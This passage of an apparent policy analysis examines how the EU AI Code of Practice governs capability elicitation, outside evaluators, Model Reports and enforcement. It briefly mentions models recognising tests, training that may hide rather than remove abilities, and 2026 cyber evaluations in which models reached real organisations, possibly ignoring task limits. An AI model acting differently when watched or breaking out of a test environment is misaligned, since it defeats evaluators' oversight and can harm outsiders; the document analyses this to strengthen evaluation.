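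- **Activations**, the numbers a model computes internally as it works, may show that it recognises a test even if it writes nothing about it.
- **Gradients**, which indicate how an output would change if the weights or the input changed slightly, help testers search for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards.

The Code doesn't specify when each kind of access is appropriate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels of access for outside testers and matched them to the standards in the Code's glossary:

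| Level | Main access to the model | Time | Proposed place under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions and answers, written reasoning, helpful-only versions, safety filters switched off | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| 2 | Also fine-tuning on the testers' own data, and probabilities of outputs | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| 3 | Also full access to activations and gradients | More than 20 business days | Beyond the state of the art |

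Charnock and colleagues suggest the first level for minor updates and low-risk models and the second for large jumps in capability. They put fine-tuning at the second level partly because OpenAI had already allowed outside testers to do it. They base the levels on public information about the access companies have granted, and acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement.

The levels help describe access, but the Code requires access to be adequate for conducting evaluations under Appendix 3 as a whole, including its elicitation standard. If testers need to fine-tune a model to elicit it properly, access without fine-tuning is inadequate, even if most companies offer nothing more. The first level is therefore enough only when testers can elicit the model properly with prompts, tools and a helpful-only version.

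Deeper access also creates security risks. Charnock and colleagues note that testers who can see output probabilities may be able to work out parts of a model's architecture. A helpful-only model could also assist a malicious tester with a cyberattack. Appendix 3.4 requires providers to take such risks into account and protect the model during the evaluation. Providers can do this by keeping the weights on their own servers or having outsiders work on their premises, so security is a better reason to control deep access than to refuse it.

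Testers must also receive relevant information, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), relevant training data, test sets and earlier results. A model might score low on a chemistry test because its system prompt forbids chemistry answers, or high because its training data contained the questions.

#### Time

The time allowed for an evaluation must suit the risk and the method, and be enough to design or adapt a test, fix its errors, run it and analyse the results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate time for most risks and methods.

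In places, Charnock and colleagues treat the 20 days as a requirement. The words "for example" count against that reading, but the glossary gives it some support by defining "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for the purpose. The final wording is also firmer than the third draft, under which 20 days only "could" indicate enough time. A provider that allows less time should therefore have to explain why its case is unusual, for instance because it is rerunning an automated test that it built for an earlier model.

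Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually can't build their own scaffolds or repeat failed tests, so the length of the testing period matters for elicitation. They also report that outside testers of two Anthropic models had only a week.

It is unclear whether testers must have access to the model for all 20 days. A provider could try to count days that testers spent preparing before they got access. Testers can write tasks in advance, but they can't find out which prompts and scaffolds suit a model until they use it. One drawback of a long testing period is that the provider may keep training the model and release a different version from the one tested.

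#### Computing power and engineers

The final Code keeps the third draft's rules on computing power for long and repeated runs, and on engineers who look for software bugs and refusals that lower a score.

Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks, and the records show that 25 of the 70 failures were crashes or refusals. The model solved 40% of the 75 tasks it properly attempted, so the reported 30% is too low. The 40% is only a rough correction, since the 25 excluded tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest. The testers should fix the bug behind the crashes, use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and run those tasks again, so the budget has to cover repeat runs.

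### Outside evaluators before release

Appendix 3.5 requires providers to have qualified independent outsiders, as well as their own testers, evaluate a model. The duty applies to each systemic risk separately, so an outside test of hacking skills doesn't satisfy the duty for harmful manipulation.

An evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and can reach its own conclusions. The Code doesn't forbid providers from paying evaluators. A fee for one project probably doesn't make a firm dependent, but a firm that earns most of its income from one developer would find it hard to claim independence. Evaluators must also have expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect any confidential information they need.

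Outside evaluators must receive the same kinds of access, information, time and resources as internal teams. The provider may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests in ways that undermine the evaluation's integrity, unless the evaluators expressly permit it. This rule protects the evaluators and also their tests, because a provider that kept the questions could train its next model on them.

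#### The two exceptions

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises it as covering a model "already proven comparably safe", which is stricter than the Code. The provider itself judges whether its model meets this condition and justifies that judgement in the Model Report.

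The second exception applies if the provider fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite an early search. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days, twice as long as the minimum in the third draft. A provider that also allows 20 business days for the evaluation has to start searching at least eight weeks before release, unless it already has a suitable evaluator under contract.

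This exception closely resembles one that Soder and Oueslati (2025), who support outside testing, proposed in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*. They wanted outside assessments by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified evaluator. They argued that companies have a profit motive to test leniently and that testers have great discretion over their methods. They included the exemption because evaluators were scarce, and they intended the default to encourage new ones to enter the market. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, which the Code doesn't provide for.

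Muller and Teilhard De Chardin welcomed the duty in *GPAI Code of Practice* but warned of unspecified "potential loopholes". One likely loophole is that a provider can release a model without outside evaluators if its search for qualified ones fails. The provider writes the public call and sets the fee, timetable and confidentiality terms, so qualified evaluators may decline if it offers poor terms.

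The Code limits this exception in three ways. A provider without an outside evaluator must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must justify its use of the exception in the Model Report. It must also offer evaluators adequate access and time, so a call for evaluators that offers three days and a restricted interface does not count as a search for the kind of evaluation the Code requires.

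The effect of the added uncertainty depends on the provider's own test result. Suppose the provider would normally accept a score of up to 35% but lowers this limit to 25% because it found no outside evaluator. A model that scored 30% would no longer pass, but one that scored 12% still would. The stricter limit therefore matters least when the provider's own score is low, which may be because its testers under-elicited the model. The Code doesn't specify how much stricter the decision must be, so the rule discourages a half-hearted search for an evaluator only if the AI Office examines the terms on which the provider searched.

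### Access for outside researchers after release

Measure 3.5, on monitoring models after release, has a separate rule on independent evaluators that is easy to confuse with the one in Appendix 3.5. METR, an organisation specialising in AI evaluations, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the Code. The framework likewise includes independent assessors in its section on monitoring after release.

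| | Appendix 3.5 | Measure 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| When | During a full risk assessment, including the one before release | After release |
| Purpose | A full evaluation for the decision on risk | Finding information that could change that decision |
| Who takes part | Evaluators the provider appoints | An adequate number of evaluators, whom the provider selects using published criteria |
| What they receive | Adequate access, information, time, computing power and engineering support | Adequate free access to the most capable released version, its least-mitigated counterpart, and the written reasoning of both where available |
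| If a search fails | The provider may proceed, but must count the added uncertainty | No exception |
| If the model is similarly safe or safer | No duty | No duty |

The provider may give access through an API, on its own premises or in other ways. It must not retaliate against evaluators for their tests or for publishing what they find, as long as they follow rules such as not intentionally disrupting the service or misusing users' data. It can delay publication for up to 30 business days after it learns of the findings, and longer only in exceptional cases.

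Charnock and colleagues use Measure 3.5 to argue that outsiders should get better access before release. If providers must give outsiders the least-mitigated version of a model and its written reasoning after release, the security risks and costs of doing so earlier are probably similar. The argument is persuasive, although an unreleased model may contain trade secrets that competitors can't yet observe. A provider could protect these through confidentiality agreements, which Appendix 3.5 already allows it to require.

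The later access helps with under-elicitation because more people can try more scaffolds over a longer period. But it can't replace testing before release. If a researcher discovers in the third month that a model is much better at hacking than its provider thought, criminals may have discovered this too, and a provider that has published the weights can't take them back.

### The safety margin in the risk decision

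Under Measure 4.1, providers must decide in advance how much risk they will accept. For each of the four compulsory risks they define tiers based on the model's capabilities, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. They then compare the model with these tiers and leave a safety margin. As in the third draft, the margin must allow for under-elicitation, errors in similar past assessments and later improvements in capability. It must also allow for the chance that safeguards will fail or someone will get around them.

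The Code sets no figure for the safety margin, but a provider can estimate one from its own record. Suppose its last model solved 30% of a set of hacking tasks before release and 42% six months later, when users had found a better scaffold. The provider had underestimated the model by 12 percentage points. If it regards 50% as dangerous and expects the same error again, it should accept a measured score of no more than 38%. If it expects the error to grow in proportion to the score, the limit falls to about 36% (50 ÷ 1.4). Both limits allow only for improvements like the last one, and one earlier model is little evidence, so a cautious provider would leave a wider margin.

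A provider can change such limits later by updating its Safety and Security Framework. It must explain how and why it made the change and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it internally, but it doesn't need the Office's consent. CSET argued in July 2025 that defining the limits beforehand stops a provider from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin objected that providers still decide for themselves which risks are acceptable. Their objection is stronger, because a provider can relax a limit shortly before a launch, although doing so leaves a record.

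### What the Model Report must contain

The Model Report is the AI Office's main source of information on how well a provider elicited a model. Under Measure 7.3, it must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and describe the tasks, the scoring and how the testers elicited the model. It must also compare scores across model versions and test settings and, where possible, with human results. For example, if a model scored 20% without tools and 70% with them, the AI Office should see both scores.

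The report must describe the access and resources that internal and outside evaluators received. Outside evaluators can instead give the AI Office this information about their own work directly, which makes it easier for them to report that they had too little time.

#### Risk with safeguards and with full elicitation

The provider must compare the risk from the model with its safeguards in place and the risk "with the model fully elicited". The text doesn't expressly require the provider to remove the safeguards for the second estimate, but the comparison would be of little use if they stayed in place.

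If a model with its safeguards answers 2% of a set of dangerous biology questions, but a helpful-only version with search tools answers 60%, the provider's case for release depends almost entirely on the safeguards. Appendix 3.3 requires the provider to test the safeguards more thoroughly the more its decision depends on them, including against people who try to break them. If the helpful-only version also answered only 2%, the safeguards would matter much less, but the AI Office would have more reason to ask how hard the testers had tried to elicit the model's capabilities.

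#### The random samples

For each relevant evaluation, the provider must include at least five random samples of what the model received and produced. If the AI Office asks for more, the provider must supply a sufficiently large number. It must also provide any other record of the model's work that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

Five samples are enough to reveal a common fault but not a rare one. If a software bug spoiled half of the runs, the chance that at least one of five random samples would show it is about 97% (1 − 0.5^5). The chance falls to 67% if the bug spoiled a fifth of the runs, and to 23% if it spoiled one in 20. The AI Office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-20 fault, assuming its staff would recognise it.

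Because the samples are selected at random, a provider can't choose only runs that look good. The samples show details that a summary might leave out, such as whether the model lost track of its earlier steps or ran out of time. They can't show what a better scaffold would have achieved, so the AI Office has to read them together with the description of the elicitation work.

#### When the AI Office receives the report

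Providers must normally give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they release the model, without redactions except where national security law requires them. They don't have to wait for approval. The Code lets a provider deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith.

In that case the provider has to send an interim report without delay. It must contain the reasons for accepting the risk, including details of the safety margin, and information on material changes to the wider risk landscape. It can leave out the evaluation results, the account of the elicitation work and the random samples. The AI Office may therefore have the provider's reasons for considering the model safe, but not the evidence needed to check them, for three weeks after a release. The provider must still finish its risk assessment before release.

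Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail where their size and capacity make this necessary. They can also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations.

### Updates and records

When something requires a new risk assessment, such as a material improvement in evaluation methods, the provider must also update its Model Report under Measure 7.6. The provider should complete the update within a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it, but the Code doesn't set a number of days.

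A provider can reduce this uncertainty by being specific in its Model Report, which must list the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's reasons would no longer hold. For example, it could write that it will reassess the model if anyone publishes a scaffold that raises the model's score on hacking tasks by ten percentage points. The AI Office can check such a condition more easily than a general promise to follow new research.

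The provider gives some information to the AI Office only on request. Under Measure 10.1, this includes detailed descriptions of the evaluations, which the provider must keep for at least ten years after release. The provider must also keep track of its key decisions and, if it relies on a best practice or state-of-the-art method to show that it follows the Code, its justification for choosing that method.

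These records could help settle whether a provider reached the state of the art, because they should include its reasons for choosing one scaffold over another. But the duty to justify covers the methods a provider used, so its reasons for not fine-tuning a model appear in the records only if that was a "key decision". The ten-year rule also comes before the passage on decisions and justifications, so it is unclear whether the rule applies to them. A provider can gather this material when the AI Office asks for it, but a note written at the time of the test is better evidence than an explanation written two years later.

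### What the public sees

Measure 10.2 requires providers to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Providers do not have to publish a Model Report summary for a similarly safe or safer model.

| Information | AI Office | Public |
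|---|---|---|
| General results and safeguards | In the Model Report | In the summary, where publication is necessary |
| How testers elicited the model | In the Model Report | No specific duty to publish |
| Access and time that testers received | In the Model Report, or from outside evaluators | No specific duty to publish |
| Random samples | At least five per relevant evaluation, more on request | No specific duty to publish |
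| Details of the safety margin | In the Model Report | No specific duty to publish |
| Outside evaluators' reports | With the Model Report, if available and confidentiality allows | The evaluators keep control over publication |
| Reasons for choosing a method | On request | No specific duty to publish |

CSET criticised these limits because they significantly reduce public scrutiny. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin were more positive and saw even redacted publication as a precedent for public accountability. For elicitation, CSET's criticism is more convincing, because a summary can comply with Measure 10.2 without mentioning scaffolds, the number of attempts or the length of the tests.

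Some secrecy is justified, because a full account of the elicitation work could help attackers. But attackers would rarely benefit from knowing that testers had 20 days, made ten attempts per task and used a helpful-only version of the model. With these facts, other researchers could judge much better how much a low score means.

The public may learn more from the outside evaluators who get access after release, because they can publish their findings even if the provider objects. They can show that a model does better with a different scaffold. But without the provider's account of its testing, they may not be able to tell whether the provider had tried a similar one.

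## What providers did in the first year, August 2025 to August 2026

Signatories send their Model Reports to the AI Office, and the unredacted versions are not public, so outsiders can't check directly how well providers followed Appendix 3.2 in the first year. Most of the public evidence comes from system cards, the documents about testing and safety that developers publish with new models. If a system card doesn't mention scaffolds or repeated attempts, that doesn't prove a breach, because the company may have used them in its tests without reporting it there.

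### What developers disclosed about elicitation

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compared the published documents of eight developers with Appendix 3.2. It found accounts of elicitation from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It marked Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as "Not Mentioned".

Anthropic's account of testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered the most elicitation techniques. Its testers allowed flexible token limits in hacking tests and five attempts at long virology tasks. They rewrote prompts after studying the model's failures and used helpful-only versions of the model in tests on weapons.

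Google's testers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 parallel attempts at hacking tasks. In tests of machine-learning research, they used either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Both total about 32 hours, so comparing them can show whether the model does better with many short attempts or fewer long ones.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had 12 attempts at each hacking challenge. It also said it used helpful-only versions, scaffolds and better prompts where relevant, but did not specify in its system card which tests used them. A reader seeing a low biology score therefore can't tell whether the model refused to answer.

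None of the entries describes training a model to imitate a well-equipped attacker. OpenAI's "custom post-training" comes closest, but the institute's only example of it is a helpful-only version. The lack of such training does not necessarily fall short of the Code, since fine-tuning is only one of the examples in Appendix 3.2.

The comparison also came early, since Google has until August 2027 to bring Gemini 2.5 Pro into compliance. Its successor, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), appeared in July 2026, used evidence up to 3 June and added Mistral. The two editions compare as follows:

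| Developer | Elicitation disclosed by November 2025 | Elicitation disclosed by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Test-time compute, scaffolds, tools, revised prompts, helpful-only versions | Tools, standard and experimental scaffolds, extended reasoning in some tests, helpful-only versions |
| OpenAI | Repeated attempts and tools; other techniques without details | Repeated attempts, tools, high test-time compute in one test, a version with fewer refusals |
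| Google DeepMind | Scaffolds, tools, repeated attempts, prompts | Scaffolds, tools including web search, hacking tests with and without longer reasoning |
| Meta | None | Scaffold with a command line and Python, helpful-only version |
| xAI | None | Benchmark scores, but no comparable account of elicitation |
| Z.ai | None | One hacking benchmark, not as part of a risk assessment |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | None | No biological or cyber evaluation |
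| Mistral | Not covered | No biological or cyber evaluation |

Meta's disclosures improved the most, although Meta refused to sign the Code. Mistral signed the whole Code and xAI signed its safety chapter, but both published far less than Meta. The Code is therefore unlikely to be the main reason Meta's disclosures improved. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, may have contributed. Mistral's limited disclosure is weak evidence of a breach, because Mistral may have told the AI Office more than it published, and the elicitation standard applies only if its model poses systemic risk.

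A panel of seven experts graded the companies on risk assessment, giving Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D-, and the other four an F. These grades combine six indicators, including external testing and bug bounties, which the experts could weight as they liked. The elicitation indicator rates how openly a company describes its methods, not how well they work. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice, and that its team had to assume official reports were truthful. An F for risk assessment therefore doesn't mean that the company breached Appendix 3.2.

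### What the published test settings reveal

The descriptions of individual tests are more useful than the grades because they show that even companies with detailed system cards sometimes tested in ways that could understate a model's abilities.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic ran hacking tests of Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning switched off and the effort setting at its default, though the model had a tool that let it reason between steps. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it solved 96% of the tasks in single attempts, so more computing power could hardly have raised the score. But Anthropic also reported single-attempt results for CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks on software vulnerabilities, where longer reasoning or more attempts might have raised the score. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities were about the same as Opus 4.6's. That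 comparison may be fair if both models had the same settings, but it doesn't show what either model could do with better settings.

Anthropic had also experimented with reducing the model's hacking abilities during training. Such training makes elicitation more important because it may hide an ability without removing it. A provider that relies on it should check whether a small amount of fine-tuning brings the ability back, since anyone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model too.

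Google's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro show that more test-time compute can also lower a score. In the hacking tests, the model did significantly worse in Deep Think, a mode with longer reasoning. Without that mode, it reached Google's alert threshold, an early-warning level below the one Google considers critical. Google tested both settings, so it could base its decision on the stronger result. For biology and AI research, however, the index lists only Deep Think as the tested version. If longer reasoning hurt performance there too, those tests understated the model's abilities.

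A lower bound on a model's capabilities is good enough only if it falls above the danger threshold. Meta tested Muse Spark on sensitive biology and chemistry tasks in an isolated computer cluster without external tools, and treated the results as a lower bound. The model still did well enough that Meta could not rule out that it would pose a high risk without safeguards. Better elicitation would probably not have changed that conclusion, though it could have shown how much depended on the safeguards.

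OpenAI likewise described its test results for GPT-5.5's ability to do AI research as a lower bound. But it concluded that the model was below its "High" level and had no plausible chance of reaching it. The missing elicitation matters more here, because a better scaffold could in principle have raised the result above the threshold. OpenAI's evidence was that GPT-5.5 did only modestly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking on internal benchmarks. That supports its conclusion if OpenAI elicited both models equally well and had tested the older one thoroughly.

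The index also records whether each company released the version it had last tested. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and described the changes. This description helps, but it can't replace a new test if the changes might have added a relevant ability.

Outside testers took part in several of these evaluations. For GPT-5.5, they included the AI security institutes of the United States and Britain, and some of the British tests allowed the model up to 100 million tokens. A budget that large is good evidence of a serious attempt to elicit the model's abilities, but not of the scaffold's quality. The index also included questions to companies about their financial and governance ties with outside evaluators, which are relevant because Appendix 3.5 requires independence.

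### How METR's template states the duty

METR's template for a Safety and Security Framework gives companies example wording, written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer. In the August 2025 version, the developer commits to using state-of-the-art elicitation techniques "to avoid underestimating model capabilities".

This is close to the Code's own wording. The template adds more when it defines a dangerous level of hacking ability as the level at which "an elicited AI model" can solve, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Because of the word "elicited", a model that solves 35% of these challenges in a bare setup and 55% with a good scaffold has reached that level, and the developer can't rely on the lower figure.

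METR's level for AI research uses a similar measure but omits the word. A developer that copied it could argue that a result obtained without elicitation counts, although that would contradict the general commitment to elicitation. Under the biology level, a model is presumed dangerous if it performs about as well on biological tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, for which the developers had already taken special precautions. Poor elicitation could therefore make a new model look weaker than these three.

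The November 2025 version, which METR also based on California's SB 53, explains when a developer should run quick checks between full assessments. These times include every doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), the end of each phase of later training, and just before the model gets new tools.

According to its summary, the November version calls for publishing summaries of Frameworks and Model Reports "to enable public accountability". The August version called for publishing them only as necessary, which is all the Code requires, so a company that adopted the newer wording would publish more than it has to.

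METR warns companies not to treat the template as a safe choice. In November it wrote that it did not believe the template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. The Code's first commitment requires a state-of-the-art Framework, so a company that copied the template unchanged would fall short in METR's judgement. The template also does not show what any provider did, since each company still has to write its own Framework and follow it.

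### Whether public benchmarks can supply the evidence

Elicitation can only raise a model's score on the tasks in a test. A benchmark of history and grammar questions can't show whether a model can break into a server, whatever scaffold is used. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how many questions in common benchmarks are relevant to the abilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk.

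The researchers reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and selected five benchmarks that these companies had used. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts, to see whether it did better. Together the six contain 194,955 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash then matched each question to any of 13 capabilities and nine propensities. To check these matches, the researchers had experts label 597 questions by hand. Agreement between the model and the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

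Questions can fall into more than one category:

| What the questions test | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 53.7% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 | 0.3% |
| Offensive cyber abilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities | 17 | 0.01% |
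| Autonomy | 5 | 0.003% |
| Evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, AI research | 0 | 0% |

Gemini may have missed some questions, but even if it missed a quarter of those on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, the true number would still be only about 23 out of nearly 195,000.

Prandi and colleagues then grouped the categories under the four risks that every signatory must assess. By their count, 88.2% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% to cyber offence and 0.4% to loss of control. The 88.2% figure is misleading because it counts every question about hallucination or bias as evidence about manipulation. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where any factual error could count as a hallucination. Getting a date wrong is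 very little evidence of a model's ability to manipulate voters. The 642 questions about manipulation, persuasion or deception are a better measure, and by that measure the benchmarks appear to cover this risk poorly too.

The choice of benchmarks explains part of the gap. The paper lists SecureBio as a benchmark used by OpenAI and Anthropic but leaves it out of the final six. The researchers also excluded coding tests. They acknowledge that companies run more specialised evaluations, often confidentially and with outside organisations. For GPT-5.5, the 2026 index lists 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio and 15 simulated network attacks. Those 15 attacks probably measure hacking ability better than thousands of multiple-choice questions would, so the number of questions is a poor guide to how well a company tests for a risk.

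The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests, which is that a provider can't meet the evaluation duty with these six benchmarks, however well it elicits the model. It doesn't show that providers fail to test for weapons or hacking. The study advises regulators to look at several kinds of evidence, such as red teaming and monitoring as well as benchmark scores. This fits the Code, which also lets providers choose among methods.

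#### An open pipeline for testing models

In September 2026, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues released a tool that addresses part of this gap (*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, 2026). They sorted 1,188 items from 19 public safety benchmarks under the same four risks and tested 18 models on them. They published the code, data and results, so others can repeat the tests or replace benchmarks they consider unsuitable.

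The pipeline tests models on each item in its original wording, in four altered forms, and in a realistic scenario. The altered forms include a paraphrase and a follow-up request to reconsider. The scenario adds instructions, invented documents and earlier conversation to the request. Responses to the original wording don't count towards the score, because that wording may have appeared in the models' training data. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means safer behaviour.

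Testing with the published wording alone would have been misleading about several models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 72 on the original items and 52 in the scenarios, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 87 on the original items to 93 in the scenarios. A tester therefore can't correct for artificial prompts by subtracting the same number of points from every model's score.

The dashboard also lets users switch from the average to a worst-case score, which counts only the least safe response to each item. This lowers the models' scores by 14 to 37 points and can change their ranking. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 31B both average 72, but in the worst case Llama falls to 36 and Gemma to 50. The worst case is often more relevant to misuse, because an attacker can reword a request until the model complies.

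Some of the drop is arithmetic, since the lowest of five results can't be higher than their average. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 85 on the altered items and 91 in the scenarios. If each response either passed or failed, and failures were independent, the model would pass all five versions of an item about 47% of the time (0.85^4 × 0.91). Its actual worst-case score was 73, so its failures seem to be concentrated on certain items. A provider could use that information to fix specific weaknesses that an average would hide.

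Rewording can also change what a question tests. In a small sample of 96 pairs, a human reviewer judged that 83% of the altered items preserved the original harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did. Some of the low worst-case scores may therefore come from questions that had become easier or harder, especially those about manipulation.

For Appendix 3.2, the pipeline's main limitation is that it mostly measures whether a model behaves safely, not how capable it is. A model that refuses every question about pathogens would score well even if a helpful-only version could answer them all. Users can include capability through a slider, which combines the safety score *s* with a general capability score *c*:

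score(*w*) = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

The weight *w* ranges from 0, where only safety counts, to 1, where only capability counts. At *w* = 0.5, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50 receives about 63, while a model with scores of 65 and 20 receives about 72. The second model scores higher overall, despite being less safe, because it is less capable. This is reasonable in principle, since a weak model can do less damage, but the capability score comes from a general index and not from tests of hacking or weapons skills with good elicitation.

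The researchers say the dashboard is not meant to certify that a model or provider is safe or complies with the law. This warning is needed because, in a survey of 21 users, 20 felt they understood what the score represented, but only 10 felt they understood what it did not represent. The pipeline is most useful as a check on safeguards and ordinary behaviour. The AI Office or an outside researcher could rerun it on a released model without the provider's help, but would still need the provider's capability tests to judge the risk.

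### The Signatory Taskforce

According to the European Commission, the signatories also established the Signatory Taskforce, a forum chaired by the AI Office, to promote consistent application of the Code. The taskforce's rules of procedure are in a document called the Vademecum.

At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about models' real use and behaviour could help monitor them after release and assess systemic risks. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that this information could complement evaluations before release.

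This could improve elicitation in two ways. A provider can use data on which scaffolds and tools customers choose to help match its tests to the expected use. For example, it might discover that many customers run the model for hours with persistent memory, while its own tests stop after 30 minutes. It can also compare what users achieved with what it had predicted from its tests, and set its next safety margin accordingly.

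Usage data can't replace tests before release, though, because they don't exist until people have the model. They also cover only what users have tried, so they don't show what a determined attacker could achieve. They are weakest where a provider has released the weights, because people can then run the model on their own computers, where the provider can't observe how they use it.

The taskforce might also help providers agree on good elicitation methods. But this would only establish best practice, so it could raise standards at weaker providers without settling what the Code requires of the strongest.

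### When cyber tests reached real organisations

In the summer of 2026, models in cyber evaluations reached real organisations. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July and later resumed them.

The elicitation standard makes such accidents more serious, because it pushes testers to give a model good tools and plenty of computing power, and to minimize its refusals. The 2026 index describes Anthropic's Mythos as able to find unknown software vulnerabilities and write working exploits without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 per run. Testing such a model is safe only if something other than its own restraint keeps it from reaching outsiders.

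#### Realistic tools in a closed environment

Testers can usually place the restrictions around the model instead of inside it. A firewall that blocks outside connections doesn't lower the model's score if the target is a copy of a company network inside the test environment. Appendix 3.2 allows this, because its example of matching the expected use is "equivalent" scaffolds and tools, not identical ones. Testers can, for instance, give the model local copies of the websites and software packages it would normally download.

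Appendix 3.4 requires providers to protect the model during the evaluation, so the two appendices are compatible for most tests. Providers should make the tasks and tools realistic and keep the environment closed. A written instruction to stay within the test is not enough, because an evaluation is partly meant to check whether the model follows such instructions.

The duties do conflict when a task needs the live internet. Google left two of the seven tasks in an AI research benchmark out of its tests because they required internet access, and Meta's isolated cluster had no external tools. Tests restricted in this way provide less information about what a model can do. A provider can accept that limitation if it reports the result as a lower bound and widens its safety margin, but it shouldn't present the result as what the model could do with full access. A closed environment may also look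 artificial, which makes it easier for a model to recognise the test.

It is less clear which rule a provider breaks if a model harms an outsider during a test. The security rule in Appendix 3.4 fits the theft or misuse of a model better than an attack by the model. Article 55(1)(b) covers systemic risks from a model's development or use, and a test is plausibly part of one or the other, but a single break-in may be too small to count as a systemic risk. The better argument is that the break-in shows a weakness in the provider's controls that could lead to much greater harm with a more capable model.

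An incident of this kind is also evidence about the model, because a model that gets into a real organisation's systems has overcome real defences, which no simulation can fully reproduce. It may also have ignored the limits of its task, or it may have misidentified the real system as part of the test. Signatories must give the AI Office records of a model's work that materially affect the understanding of a risk, so the logs of a serious incident belong in the Model Report even if the model's benchmark score was low.

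#### Whether a halt affects compliance

A halt doesn't in itself breach the Code, because signatories don't have to run full evaluations continuously. The effect depends on what falls due while the tests are suspended:

- **A new model:** If outside testers had not finished evaluating its hacking abilities before the halt, the provider would normally have to delay the release.
- **A six-monthly assessment:** A halt of a few weeks matters only if it makes the provider miss the date.
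- **Outside research after release:** A short suspension for security reasons probably leaves access adequate under Measure 3.5, but a long one might not.

Neither exception to outside testing before release covers a provider that stops the tests of an available, qualified evaluator. The provider could continue its own tests in a safer environment, but those don't satisfy the separate duty to involve outside evaluators.

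Anthropic's halt began ten days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, while the AI Office's first-year promise of good faith towards signatories still applied. Anthropic's assessment deadlines are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the halt delayed any assessments. Stopping unsafe tests is more consistent with the Code than continuing them to meet a deadline.

The hardest case is an incident that itself requires a new risk assessment, because the provider may then need to test the model's hacking abilities more thoroughly just when it has stopped testing them. The Code sets no fixed deadline for updating the Model Report, so the provider can take some time to secure the test environment first. But the model may still be on sale, and its earlier test results may no longer be a reliable guide to its risk. Until the new tests are complete, the provider should assume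 that the model is more dangerous than its last test score suggested, and restrict access to its hacking abilities if existing safeguards leave too small a safety margin.

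## The AI Office's powers and first enforcement steps since August 2026

Until August 2026, the Commission could ask providers how they had tested their models, but it couldn't compel them to answer or to give it access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos after four or five meetings with the company, although the British AI Security Institute had already tested the model.

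Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand both information and access, mostly acting through the AI Office. It has four main powers it could use if it suspects that a provider elicited a model badly:

| Power | When the Commission may use it | Possible use in an elicitation case |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | To assess whether a provider complies | Obtain records of scaffolds, attempts and computing power |
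| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | If the information it requested is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Test the model with better elicitation |
| Request measures (Article 93) | If necessary and appropriate, with a further condition for risk mitigation | Have the provider add safeguards or restrict the model |
| Fine the provider (Article 101) | If the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules or obstructed the Commission | Penalise a poor evaluation or a misleading answer |

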